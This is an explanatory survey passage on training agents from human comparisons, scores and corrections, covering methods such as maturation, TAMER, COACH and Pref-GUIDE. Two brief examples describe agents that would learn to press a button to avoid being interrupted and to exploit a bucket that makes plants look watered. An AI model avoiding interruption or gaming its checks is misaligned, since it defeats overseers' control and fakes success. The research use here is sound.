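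Frye and Feige fit the policy directly for two reasons. An agent with a learned reward still has to find the best behaviour by trial and error, and some of those trials may be dangerous. Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of a reward model.

### How many mistakes do the questions prevent?

In the main experiment, an agent on a small island had to reach a goal, and stepping into the water killed it and ended the run. Frye and Feige trained agents from scratch 1,000 times with each method and measured the average number of deaths before the agent learned the optimal policy.

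| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons of recorded clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Recorded clips only | 47 | None | 51 |
| Pausing, $p = 0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Pausing, $p = 0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agent that only recorded clips needed about as many answers as the most cautious agent (51 versus 49), but it died 47 times, while the cautious agent usually died at most once. A trainer who reviews recordings can object to a step into the water only after the agent has taken it.

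Frye and Feige's simulated trainer answered every question correctly because it knew the true reward function and calculated exactly how much reward each option could lead to. A careful person might do nearly as well on an island where the water is in plain view. Errors would matter more in a harder setting, because the agent carries out each answer immediately. At the error rate of Ibarz and colleagues' contractors, 49 questions would produce between two and five wrong answers. Frye and Feige say their assumptions about trainers need testing with real people in more complicated environments.

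In another of their grids, entering a certain cell carries a 50 per cent risk that the agent will freeze for the rest of the run, which represents a person interrupting it. A button removes that risk. An agent rewarded for speed learns to press the button, but after asking the simulated trainer 50 questions, Frye and Feige's agent did not press it in any of 100 trials. The result is little evidence of what human trainers would achieve, because the simulated trainer's preferences already ruled out avoiding interruption, but it does show that the policy learned this preference from few answers.

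In some grids, the agent had to move a box without getting it stuck in a corner. Agents that had already practised with the trainer in 20 or 40 of these grids also needed fewer questions in ten new ones.

### How can the agent see further than its trainer?

An agent that copies one-step choices can only be as far-sighted as the person making them. If the trainer doesn't know about the puddle, every answer at the fork will teach the robot to head towards it. Frye and Feige address this by lengthening the clips in stages, which they call maturation.

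The agent first learns a policy $\pi_1$ from comparisons of single steps. It then learns a second policy, $\pi_2$, from comparisons of two-step clips. Both clips in a comparison start in the same state. $\pi_2$ chooses a different first action for each clip, and $\pi_1$ chooses the second action in both. The trainer's answer trains only $\pi_2$, and only on the first action. In the third stage, $\pi_3$ chooses the first action, $\pi_2$ the second and $\pi_1$ the third, and later stages follow the same pattern.

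The least far-sighted policy, $\pi_1$, finishes each clip because the last move has to be good by the trainer's own standards, and $\pi_1$ has learned exactly those standards. Frye and Feige give the example of a trainer who can see one move ahead in chess. If $\pi_2$ made the last move, it might set up a checkmate two moves later. The trainer would not see the point of the move and might reject the clip.

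On the wet floor, suppose the corridors are too narrow for the robot to turn round in. The trainer believes that the floor is dry, but counts the cost of the puddle once it appears in a clip. The trainer adds the rewards in the clip to the return expected afterwards:

| Clip length | Short route | Dry route | Trainer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −1 + 2 = +1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | Short route |
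| 2 steps | −2 + 3 = +1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | Short route |
| 3 steps | −7 + 4 = −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 | Dry route |

The robot learns the wrong turn from the first two rounds of questions. In the third round, the puddle appears on the screen, and the same trainer corrects the mistake without needing to learn about floors first.

More generally, Frye and Feige show that lengthening the clips amounts to value iteration, a standard algorithm for calculating optimal behaviour. Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of each state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of the next reward and the value of the state that follows, and the values converge to the optimal ones. The argument starts from the assumption that the trainer compares clips of length $T$ by the quantity

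$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1} + V_p(s_T)$$

where $V_p(s_T)$ is the return the trainer would expect from the end of the clip onwards by following a policy of the trainer's own.

- With one-step clips, the trainer compares $r_0 + V_p(s_1)$, so $\pi_1$ learns to choose the action that makes this largest. The largest value is $V_1(s_0) = \max_{a_0}[r_0 + V_p(s_1)]$.
- With two-step clips, $\pi_1$ chooses the second action, so the last two terms, $r_1 + V_p(s_2)$, add up to $V_1(s_1)$. The trainer is now in effect comparing $r_0 + V_1(s_1)$, and $\pi_2$ learns to maximise that.
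- The same substitution works at every length, which gives $V_T(s_0) = \max_{a_0}[r_0 + V_{T-1}(s_1)]$.

The last formula is the value iteration update. The trainer's policy supplies only the initial guess, and its influence shrinks as the clips get longer. The trainer only has to recognise a better result, without understanding the agent's strategy. But the proof assumes that the trainer always answers correctly, that the environment is deterministic, and that the compared clips start in the same state. It also assumes that each policy is fully learned in every state that matters before the next stage begins.

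Maturation also avoids the credit assignment problem, because the loss uses only the first action of each clip, however long the clip is. This is reasonable because the two clips start in the same state and finished policies choose every action after the first. If one clip turns out better, the first action must be the reason. That conclusion isn't guaranteed when a reward model is fitted to arbitrary pairs of clips.

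Frye and Feige tested the idea in a simulated garden where plants dry out at random and the agent has ten steps in which to water them. The simulated trainer walked clockwise round the garden, which waters about two plants per run. One-step clips were enough for the agent to learn to step anticlockwise if there was a dry plant that way. After 1,000 questions at each clip length from one to four, it came close to the performance of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which watered more than five plants per run. The garden also contained a bucket that made every plant look watered to anyone standing in it, which the researchers had to remove for the ordinary agent because it would have exploited it. The result suggests that the method can work even where chance plays a part, which the proof leaves out, although the agent was trained on 4,000 error-free answers for a task of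 only ten steps.

### Preferences inside an ordinary learning algorithm

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a similar loss into soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic maximises return plus a bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied, so that it goes on exploring. The new method, Dual-Feedback Actor, keeps this goal but updates the policy by fitting it to preferences, with the formula

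$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^\alpha}{\pi(a^+ \mid s)^\alpha + \pi(a^- \mid s)^\alpha}$$

where $a^+$ is the preferred action and $a^-$ the rejected one. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the fraction in Frye and Feige's loss.

The paper proves what such a policy converges to. Suppose the trainer's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores $\beta Q^*(s,a)$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent trainer and $Q^*$ includes the bonus for variety. Suppose also that every pair of actions is equally likely to come up. Then the loss has a single minimum:

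$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{(\beta/\alpha)\, Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{(\beta/\alpha)\, Q^*(s,a')}}$$

This is also the target policy of soft actor-critic if the weight on variety is $\alpha/\beta$. The agent can therefore learn the same policy from comparisons as from rewards.

At the fork, a small enough $\alpha$ makes the robot more decisive than its trainer. Suppose the Q-values of the two turns differ by 2, $\beta = 1$, and the robot has no more choices to make afterwards. The trainer then picks the dry turn 88 per cent of the time. The fitted robot also takes it 88 per cent of the time with $\alpha = 1$, but 98 per cent of the time with $\alpha = 0.5$.

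In experiments on six simulated control tasks, a program rather than people generated the preferences, using Q-values that the agent had estimated from ordinary rewards. Since the agent had rarely tried two actions in exactly the same state, the program took the second action from the most similar state in memory. The method performed as well as soft actor-critic or better, and it improved more steadily. This shows that converting rewards into preference pairs loses little information useful for training, but the agent still needed the rewards to estimate the Q-values.

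In a separate grid-world test without rewards, simulated trainers compared whole runs. The new method learned faster than agents with a reward model and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. Each answer in the main version of the test was the majority vote of 500 simulated trainers, which is right about 99 per cent of the time even if each trainer is right only 55 per cent of the time. The researchers report the same pattern with fewer voters. To learn from whole runs, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in each run. Every action in the winning run is then reinforced equally, so credit assignment is a problem again. The theorem covers comparisons between two actions in the same state, but these have not yet been tested with people.

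### When there are infinitely many actions

A robot arm sets a speed and direction for its hand at every moment, so it has infinitely many possible actions, and a trainer can compare only a few of them. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two actions in a pair, so a policy that gives them 9 per cent and 1 per cent fits the trainer's answer exactly as well as one that gives them 0.09 and 0.01 per cent and assigns the rest to actions the trainer has never seen. The option of going back at the fork had the same problem on a smaller scale.

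*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) argues that the damage depends on the kind of policy. A Gaussian policy is a single bell curve around one preferred action. If the curve has a fixed width, it can only make the chosen action more likely than the rejected one by moving its centre towards the chosen action, so even a single pair moves the whole policy in a useful direction. More flexible policies can have several peaks, which helps when a task can be done well in several ways, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. But they can also satisfy every comparison and still have their highest peak at a bad action.

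Pairs of actions are hard to collect on real robots. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that a robot usually cannot undo an action and try another from the same state. They therefore label single actions as desirable or undesirable, based on when a person intervenes.

Li and colleagues start from corrections too, but extract more from each one. The trainer watches the robot and, when it does something wrong, either supplies a better action or indicates the direction in which the action should change. A learner that treats a correction as a pair only takes from it that the corrected action beats the robot's own. One that treats it as an exact target copies it, mistakes included. Li and colleagues interpret it as a set of acceptable actions, in one of two ways:

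- A cone opens from near the robot's action in the direction of the correction. It suits trainers who know which way to go but not how far. The designer chooses how wide the cone is.
- A ball surrounds the corrected action and leaves out the robot's original one. It suits trainers who can show roughly the right action.

The simplest such set contains every action that is closer to the correction than to what the robot did. If a robot steers at 0° and the trainer corrects it to 20°, all angles above 10° are acceptable. If it later tries 50° in the same situation and the trainer corrects it to 30°, all angles below 40° are acceptable. Together, the two corrections leave the range from 10° to 40°, although neither correction was necessarily the best angle. After each correction, the algorithm reduces the current policy's probability of choosing actions outside the set and trains the network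 towards the resulting policy. It does not store the ranges.

Li and colleagues prove that, for a task with one connected range of good actions, the overlap of the sets shrinks until only optimal actions are left. They assume that the policy keeps trying actions within the overlap, that the trainer has some chance of correcting any bad action, and that every set contains at least one optimal action. The proof covers only a single state. A robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so in practice the network has to generalise from similar ones.

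A scripted expert corrected simulated robots on four tasks. In one, the robots pushed a T-shaped block into place, and the other three involved robot arms. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the four tasks.

| Each correction treated as | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cone of acceptable actions | 93–98% | 85–97% | 85–98% |
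| A ball of acceptable actions | 96–99% | 86–100% | 0% |
| An exact target | 92–99% | 0–89% | 0–6% |
| The better action of a pair | 0–44% | 0–16% | 0–11% |

Copying the corrections works about as well as using sets when the corrections are accurate, but fails when they are noisy. The ball fails when the trainer indicates only a direction, because the optimal action may lie well outside it. The cone's opening angle also has to suit the accuracy of the trainer's directions. When the directions were off by 45°, success fell if the angle was below 90°, because the cone could miss the optimal action. With accurate directions, success fell if the angle was above 120°, because the cone included too many bad actions.

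The pairwise method, which used a flexible policy, failed completely on the three arm tasks even with accurate corrections. When Li and colleagues instead gave the robot a simpler Gaussian policy and trained it on several pairs derived from each correction, it succeeded 63 to 99.5 per cent of the time with accurate corrections. So pairs can be enough for a simple policy on a task with one good solution. The table compares ways of using corrections, which contain more information than choices between two suggestions because the trainer has to come up with the better action. A trainer who could only pick from the robot's own proposals might get worse results than any of these.

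Li and colleagues also had people correct a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. The cone method succeeded from eight of the ten hardest starting positions, while two methods that copied the same corrections exactly succeeded from three and one. Another task, catching a moving ball, is too fast for a person to demonstrate with ordinary controls. People gave occasional directional corrections to the arm's movement and, separately, to the gripper. By the end of training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40 per cent of the time and always within two attempts.

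## Is it better to compare two actions or to score one?

A comparison or a correction requires a second action, which the agent or the trainer has to come up with. An older kind of feedback needs only the action the agent has just taken. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. These action scores are quick to give, but the learning algorithm has to infer which action the trainer was judging and by what standard.

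### Predicting the trainer's score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built the TAMER method around such scores. The agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the score the trainer would give to action $a$ in state $s$, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. It tries to maximise only the next score, not the sum of all future scores as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would. Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects when scoring it.

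The agent doesn't need a separate way of exploring. If the trainer keeps marking an action as bad, its predicted score eventually falls below another action's, and the agent tries that one instead. When the trainer gives no feedback, the predicted scores don't change, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied.

This method relies heavily on the trainer's foresight, as the robot at the fork shows. If the trainer presses "bad" as the robot turns towards the wet corridor, the robot learns to turn the other way. If the trainer waits until the wheels get wet, the robot learns not to drive onto the puddle, but its predicted score for the turn stays the same, so it will keep entering the corridor and then choose another action when it reaches the puddle.

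In one test, nine people trained agents to play Tetris by scoring their actions, each of which places one piece. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. A method that learned from the game's own reward took 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. Most of the human trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agent.

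### Which action was the score for?

The Tetris agents placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could score each placement separately. In a second test, driving a car out of a steep valley, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to score single actions. Knox and Stone therefore spread each score over several recent actions. They assumed a probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay. An action that began $t_1$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_0$ seconds before it gets the credit

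$$c = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the trainer meant that action. For the car, they assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the previous one gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

The right delay depends on the task. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network for $\hat H$ so that the agent could learn from screen images of the Atari game Bowling. The trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the relevant action. The researchers assumed delays of up to 4 seconds, which worked better than a distribution that gives almost all the credit to the last 2 seconds. Because the trainers waited, they didn't have to predict the result of a throw, as they would to compare two throws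 in advance. But each score applied to about 76 actions, most of them irrelevant.

Each of the nine agents trained for 15 minutes with about 1,000 scores from its trainer, and six of them then bowled better than the people who had trained them. The original TAMER, which uses a simple linear function, learned nothing useful from the images.

Designers still have to set the delay for each task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of just over 1 second, while an earlier version of the same method used 0.2 seconds. Comparisons don't need this setting because the question already identifies the two actions.

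### Why the same action earns praise and then punishment

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as the agent improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without entering certain cells. After each step, the trainer moved a slider from −50 to 50, which ranged from punishments such as a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

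The researchers had secretly programmed the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs, a "bad" dog walked through the forbidden cells, an "alright" dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. The average score for the first step of that run was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Trainers praised the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour, and otherwise punished it.

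MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a score is best modelled as the action's advantage under the agent's current policy, $Q^\pi - V^\pi$. Suppose the wet-floor robot can also take a second dry route of 7 steps, with a return of 5 − 7 = −2, and that it nearly always takes the same route. A trainer who scores by advantage would then give these scores:

| Robot's usual route | Score for the 6-step dry route | Score for the 7-step dry route | Score for the wet route |
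|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| 7-step dry | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6-step dry | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The best route earns high praise at first and none once it has become a habit. The 7-step route earns praise from a trainer used to the wet route and punishment from one used to the 6-step route. The baseline, $V^\pi$, rises as the robot improves, so scores from different stages of training are not comparable. If the 7-step route gets +1 early on and the 6-step route gets +1 later, a network that learned from those two scores would predict that the routes are equally good.

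In a comparison, the second action is the baseline. The difference between the 6-step and 7-step routes is 1 in every row of the table, because subtracting one advantage from the other cancels $V^\pi$. A trainer can therefore give the same answer at any stage of training.

The dog experiment only partly fits this account. The middle column of the table corresponds to the roundabout route, and its scores are positive, zero and negative. The trainers praised the dog that had improved, but they punished the dog that had not changed, where the advantage would be zero. Their scores for the unchanged dog and the dog that had got worse did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The trainers knew that a better route existed, so some of their disapproval may have reflected a fixed standard.

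### Learning from a moving baseline

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues developed, COACH, applies each score $f$ directly to the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, and $\alpha$ is the step size. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and giving no score has no effect. If the scores equal the advantage, this rule is a standard reinforcement learning update and converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

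The baseline doesn't have to be exactly $V^\pi$. Suppose the trainer's scores are $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$, where $v(s)$ is any standard that applies equally to all actions in a state. On average, the contribution of $v$ to the update is proportional to

$$v(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A strict trainer and a lenient one therefore push the policy in the same direction, averaged over many actions. COACH also uses each score only once, when it arrives, so scores based on an outdated standard don't linger in a training set.

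TAMER is more vulnerable because it learns to predict the scores. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. That single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so TAMER's predicted score for staying still fell below its predicted score for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

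The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER it learned three of them and tended to forget earlier lessons. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew what kind of scores COACH expects. COACH can keep a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, and this record faded at different rates for different scores. An action's credit halved about every half second for scores of +1 and −1, but about every four minutes for a special score of +4, so a +4 reinforced nearly everything the robot had just done. The trainer used a ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then gave it +4, after which it went to the cylinder without the ball. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH with such a trace still converges if the scores equal the advantage.

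Other trainers may not provide them. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out that whether these algorithms converge depends critically on whether the feedback means what the algorithm assumes. They describe research in which some trainers mainly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mainly punished. In another study, the researchers could change what a trainer's silence meant by changing the instructions.

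### Turning scores into comparisons

Another way to deal with a moving baseline is to compare only scores that the trainer gave at nearly the same time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does this with data from *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 people trained agents to bowl, to find treasure in a maze and to chase an opponent through a maze. The trainers scored continuously by moving the mouse over a scale from bad to good. The system shifted every score back by 2 seconds for bowling and 1 second for the mazes. It added the scores to the game's own reward and trained a network to imitate the trainer, so that learning could continue after the person left.

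That network's task was difficult because the trainers' scores were inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* matched each trainer's scores with the clips they referred to and found that nearly identical clips from different moments had often received very different scores. The pattern was clear in the two maze tasks and weaker in bowling. The paper suggests that trainers first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. The plots alone can't rule out other causes, such as lapses of attention or mistimed scores.

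The method takes ten consecutive scores, covering about 5 seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as preferred. If the two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from the pairs in the usual way. If a trainer gives the same behaviour 0.6 early in the session and 0.1 later, the contradiction does no harm because the two scores are never compared.

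With the 15 trainers who had done best in a set of cognitive tests, reward models trained on pairs produced better agents on all three tasks than networks trained on raw scores. Performance dropped when the researchers drew pairs from the whole session instead of from 5-second windows, which supports the idea that trainers' standards drift. With all 50 trainers, however, pairs produced slightly worse agents than raw scores on the treasure hunt. Comparing scores within a short window removes slow drift, but it doesn't correct scores that are unreliable from one second to the next.

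A second version decides every pair by a vote among all 50 trainers' reward models. It gave the best results overall, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward function written by experts. But it used feedback from 50 people for each agent, while the raw-score method used feedback from one. The researchers did not test a vote among networks trained on raw scores, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from using pairs.

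These pairs also differ from the action comparisons that Frye and Feige's agent requests. The two clips usually start from different states, so a higher score may reflect a better position rather than a better choice. The pairs also come from scores rather than direct comparisons, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that people make different kinds of errors when they score and when they compare, so ranking someone's scores is not equivalent to asking for comparisons.

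### When is a score worth more?

Scoring has the greatest practical advantage over comparison when the agent can't stop. A trainer can score a moving robot without interrupting it, and nobody has to generate a second action, display it or explain what it would lead to. Warnell and colleagues' method needed only a few thousand steps of real-time play, while Christiano and colleagues' method ran about 10 million steps in a simulator to produce behaviour for people to compare.

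Scores can also carry more information. Zhang, Ji and colleagues argue that a continuous scale records degrees of approval that "good" and "bad" buttons can't. Their agents had a success rate up to 50 per cent higher than agents trained with an improved version of Deep TAMER. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the scale, though, because their agents also learned from the game's reward and the Deep TAMER agents did not.

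*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) adds that comparisons can't show whether either option is any good. If both are terrible, the trainer can only call it a tie. The paper's method, R4, uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", as *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) did. Both methods rate whole clips rather than single actions. On six simulated robot tasks, R4 matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons, given the same number of answers, although each comparison covers two clips and each rating only one. But a program produced the ratings from the true reward, without human errors. To imitate people's shifting standards, R4 merged the lowest rating levels as the agent improved and added a new level when a clip fell outside the existing range.

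Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people give 100 ratings each on one or both of two robot tasks. They reported a low workload, but they chose from 4 to 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. R4 learned better from these ratings than White and colleagues' method did. No one in this study compared pairs, so it doesn't show whether human ratings are better than human comparisons.

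R4's own loss suggests that the order of the ratings is the more dependable part. The algorithm picks one clip from each rating level, sorts the clips by the return that the reward model predicts, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mathrm{rank}_i - \mathrm{rating}_i)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of levels. Suppose three clips have ratings of 0, 1 and 2. If the model sorts them correctly, the loss is 0. If it swaps the first two, the loss is 2/3. The size of the gaps between the predicted returns makes no difference to the ideal ranking. Like *Pref-GUIDE*, R4 asks people for scores and learns from their order.

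Designers can also help people score more consistently while they are giving the scores. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the screen shows four clips that the trainer has already scored, and the trainer can revise those scores. About 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button. The reference clips keep the baseline consistent, but scoring loses some of its convenience because the trainer has to look at other clips again.

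Comparisons, like scores, can convey strength of preference. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) replaced the choice between two trajectories with a slider, so that trainers could show how strongly they preferred one. The slider significantly improved learning both in simulation and with people. Trainers found a plain choice slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, did not consider the slider more expressive.

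How useful a score's extra detail is depends on how noisy the score is. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments on various tasks that single scores were often significantly noisier than single comparisons. When the noise in comparisons was low enough, they gave more accurate estimates despite containing less detail. Those tasks did not involve training agents, and none of the experiments described here had people both score single actions and compare pairs of actions on the same task. The evidence favours comparisons when an agent can pause and offer two actions that the trainer understands. When it can't pause, scores are more practical, and they are safer to use as rankings over a few seconds than as measurements on a fixed scale.

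## Can the trainer's reward function be recovered from the answers?

Comparisons avoid the moving baseline that affects scores, but many different reward functions predict the same answers, however many questions the trainer answers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the answers leads to the same result in the intended use. This condition can fail for segment comparisons as soon as the agent starts training, while for action comparisons it usually fails only when the environment changes.

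### Segments leave out a constant per step

Suppose the trainer compares segments of equal length by adding up their rewards. Subtracting 2 from the reward for every step lowers the total of each two-step segment by 4, so the difference between them and the predicted answer stay the same. But the robot's complete runs are not equally long:

| Reward function | Short, wet route (4 steps) | Dry route (6 steps) | What the robot learns |
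|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −3 | −1 | Take the dry route |
| 2 less per step | −11 | −13 | Take the wet route |
| 2 more per step | +5 | +11 | Never arrive |

If the reward for every step is lowered by 2, the penalty per step is so large that the robot goes through the puddle to finish sooner. If the reward is raised by 2 instead, each step on dry floor earns +1, so the robot does best by wandering forever. All three reward functions fit the trainer's answers equally well.

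In Frye and Feige's grid example, the agent has to get past a box without pushing it into a corner. The reward model gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for getting the box stuck and 0 for everything else. The careful route takes 7 steps and earns +1. The shortcut takes 5 steps and reaches the goal but gets the box stuck, so it earns 0. With 1 subtracted per step, the careful route is worth −6 and the shortcut −5, so the agent takes the shortcut.

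There are several remedies:

- The designer can fix the average reward at some value. However, the value chosen affects what the agent learns. Frye and Feige point out that the designer would have to tune it again for every task, and that each bad setting could produce a dangerous agent.
- The designer can make all runs equally long. If the robot always waits at the desk until step 6, subtracting 2 per step gives −15 for the wet route and −13 for the dry one, and the dry route stays ahead. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers so often give their tasks a fixed length.
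- The trainer can compare runs of different lengths. The true rewards give the dry route an 88 per cent chance of winning a comparison of the two complete runs, while the version with 2 less per step gives it only 12 per cent, so the answers can tell them apart.
- The algorithm can learn a policy directly, as Frye and Feige's does.

### Actions leave out anything that depends only on the state

The answer to an action comparison depends only on $Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)$, so adding any function of the state, $f(s)$, to both Q-values doesn't change the answer. Unlike the constant per step, $f$ can have a different value in every state.

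At the fork, the Q-values are −1 for the dry turn and −3 for the wet one. If the item were worth 50 instead of 5, the Q-values would be 44 and 42. The difference is still 2, so no number of comparisons at the fork will reveal what the item is worth. A segment comparison judged by total reward can reveal it if the robot reaches the desk in only one of the two segments.

None of this affects the robot's choices, which depend only on the order of the actions within each state. The designer can still recover the optimal advantages by subtracting the highest score in each state from every score in that state, which gives 0 and −2 at the fork.

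The same ambiguity has a counterpart in reward functions, called potential shaping. Andrew Ng and co-workers showed in 1999 that the following change to a reward function never changes which policies are optimal:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor (1 if later rewards count fully), and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is 0 once the run has ended. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along a run, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every run from the same start. The change lowers every Q-value in a state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so it does not affect action comparisons. It can affect comparisons of segments if the trainer adds up rewards and the segments start or end in different states.

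The optimal advantage is a shaped version of the reward, with $\Phi = V^*$. For the turn towards the wet corridor, the formula gives −1 + (−2) − (−1) = −2. For the puddle, it gives −5 + 4 − (−1) = 0. An agent that uses the optimal advantage as its reward therefore learns the same optimal policy as an agent with the true reward.

### What happens when the floor dries?

Suppose the floor dries overnight. A robot that has a reward function with a term for wet floors can plan again. The short route is now worth 5 − 4 = +1 and the long one is still worth −1, so the robot switches to the short route. A robot that has stored the advantages still has −2 for the short route and 0 for the long one, so it keeps taking the long route, even though the correct advantages are now 0 for the short route and −2 for the long one.

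Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. A standard argument for doing this, given in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this on simulated robots by blocking the path they had learned to take. Robots with a copied policy, or with a learned reward that depended on both state and action, kept trying to take the blocked path. Robots with a reward that depended only on the state learned a new path.

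The second group of robots failed even though they had learned a reward. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) explains how this can happen. A shaped reward includes $\Phi(s')$, the potential of the state that an action leads to. If the reward function takes only the state and action as input, it has to encode the state that the action led to during training, and the action may later lead to a different one. The −2 for the wet turn, for example, encodes the state of the floor during training.

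*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for many models of how an expert behaves, no amount of observing the expert can guarantee a reward that still works if the discount factor changes or the environment's dynamics change even slightly. These results should also apply to action comparisons because, under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited action comparisons contain the same information as watching an expert who picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$.

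Segment comparisons can avoid this limit if the trainer judges each segment by the sum of its rewards. The reward model must still assign the penalty to the puddle rather than the corridor. If trainers judge segments some other way, the fitted "reward model" may represent something other than their reward function.

### Do people add up rewards?

The usual assumption, which Knox and colleagues call the partial-return model, is that they do. In the alternative, the regret model, people judge segments by their regret. When nothing happens by chance, this is

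$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

The first two steps of each route have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a tie. The regret is −1 − (−2 − 1) = 2 for the short route and −1 − (−2 + 1) = 0 for the dry route, so the regret model predicts that the trainer will prefer the dry route about 88 per cent of the time.

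Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

If people judged by regret, their answers would also be more informative in some ways. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons under the regret model always identify the set of optimal policies. A segment has zero regret exactly when it is optimal, so the optimal segments rank highest and show which actions are optimal in each state. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can now change the answers. For example, subtracting 2 per step would make the wet turn optimal and reverse the predicted answer.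 However, the proof guarantees only that the recovered reward function has the same optimal policies as the trainer's in the same environment, so the two functions may still differ.

The partial-return model has no such guarantee, even for a trainer who never makes a mistake. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning $w$ or losing 10. The risky action is better if $w$ is more than 10. A trainer who adds up rewards without error prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, whether $w$ is 9 or 11. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $w$ can be estimated from the trainer's occasional errors, but these are rare. The trainer would choose the safe action over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if $w$ is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11. A trainer who judges by regret prefers the risky action when $w$ is 11, even in a clip where it loses.

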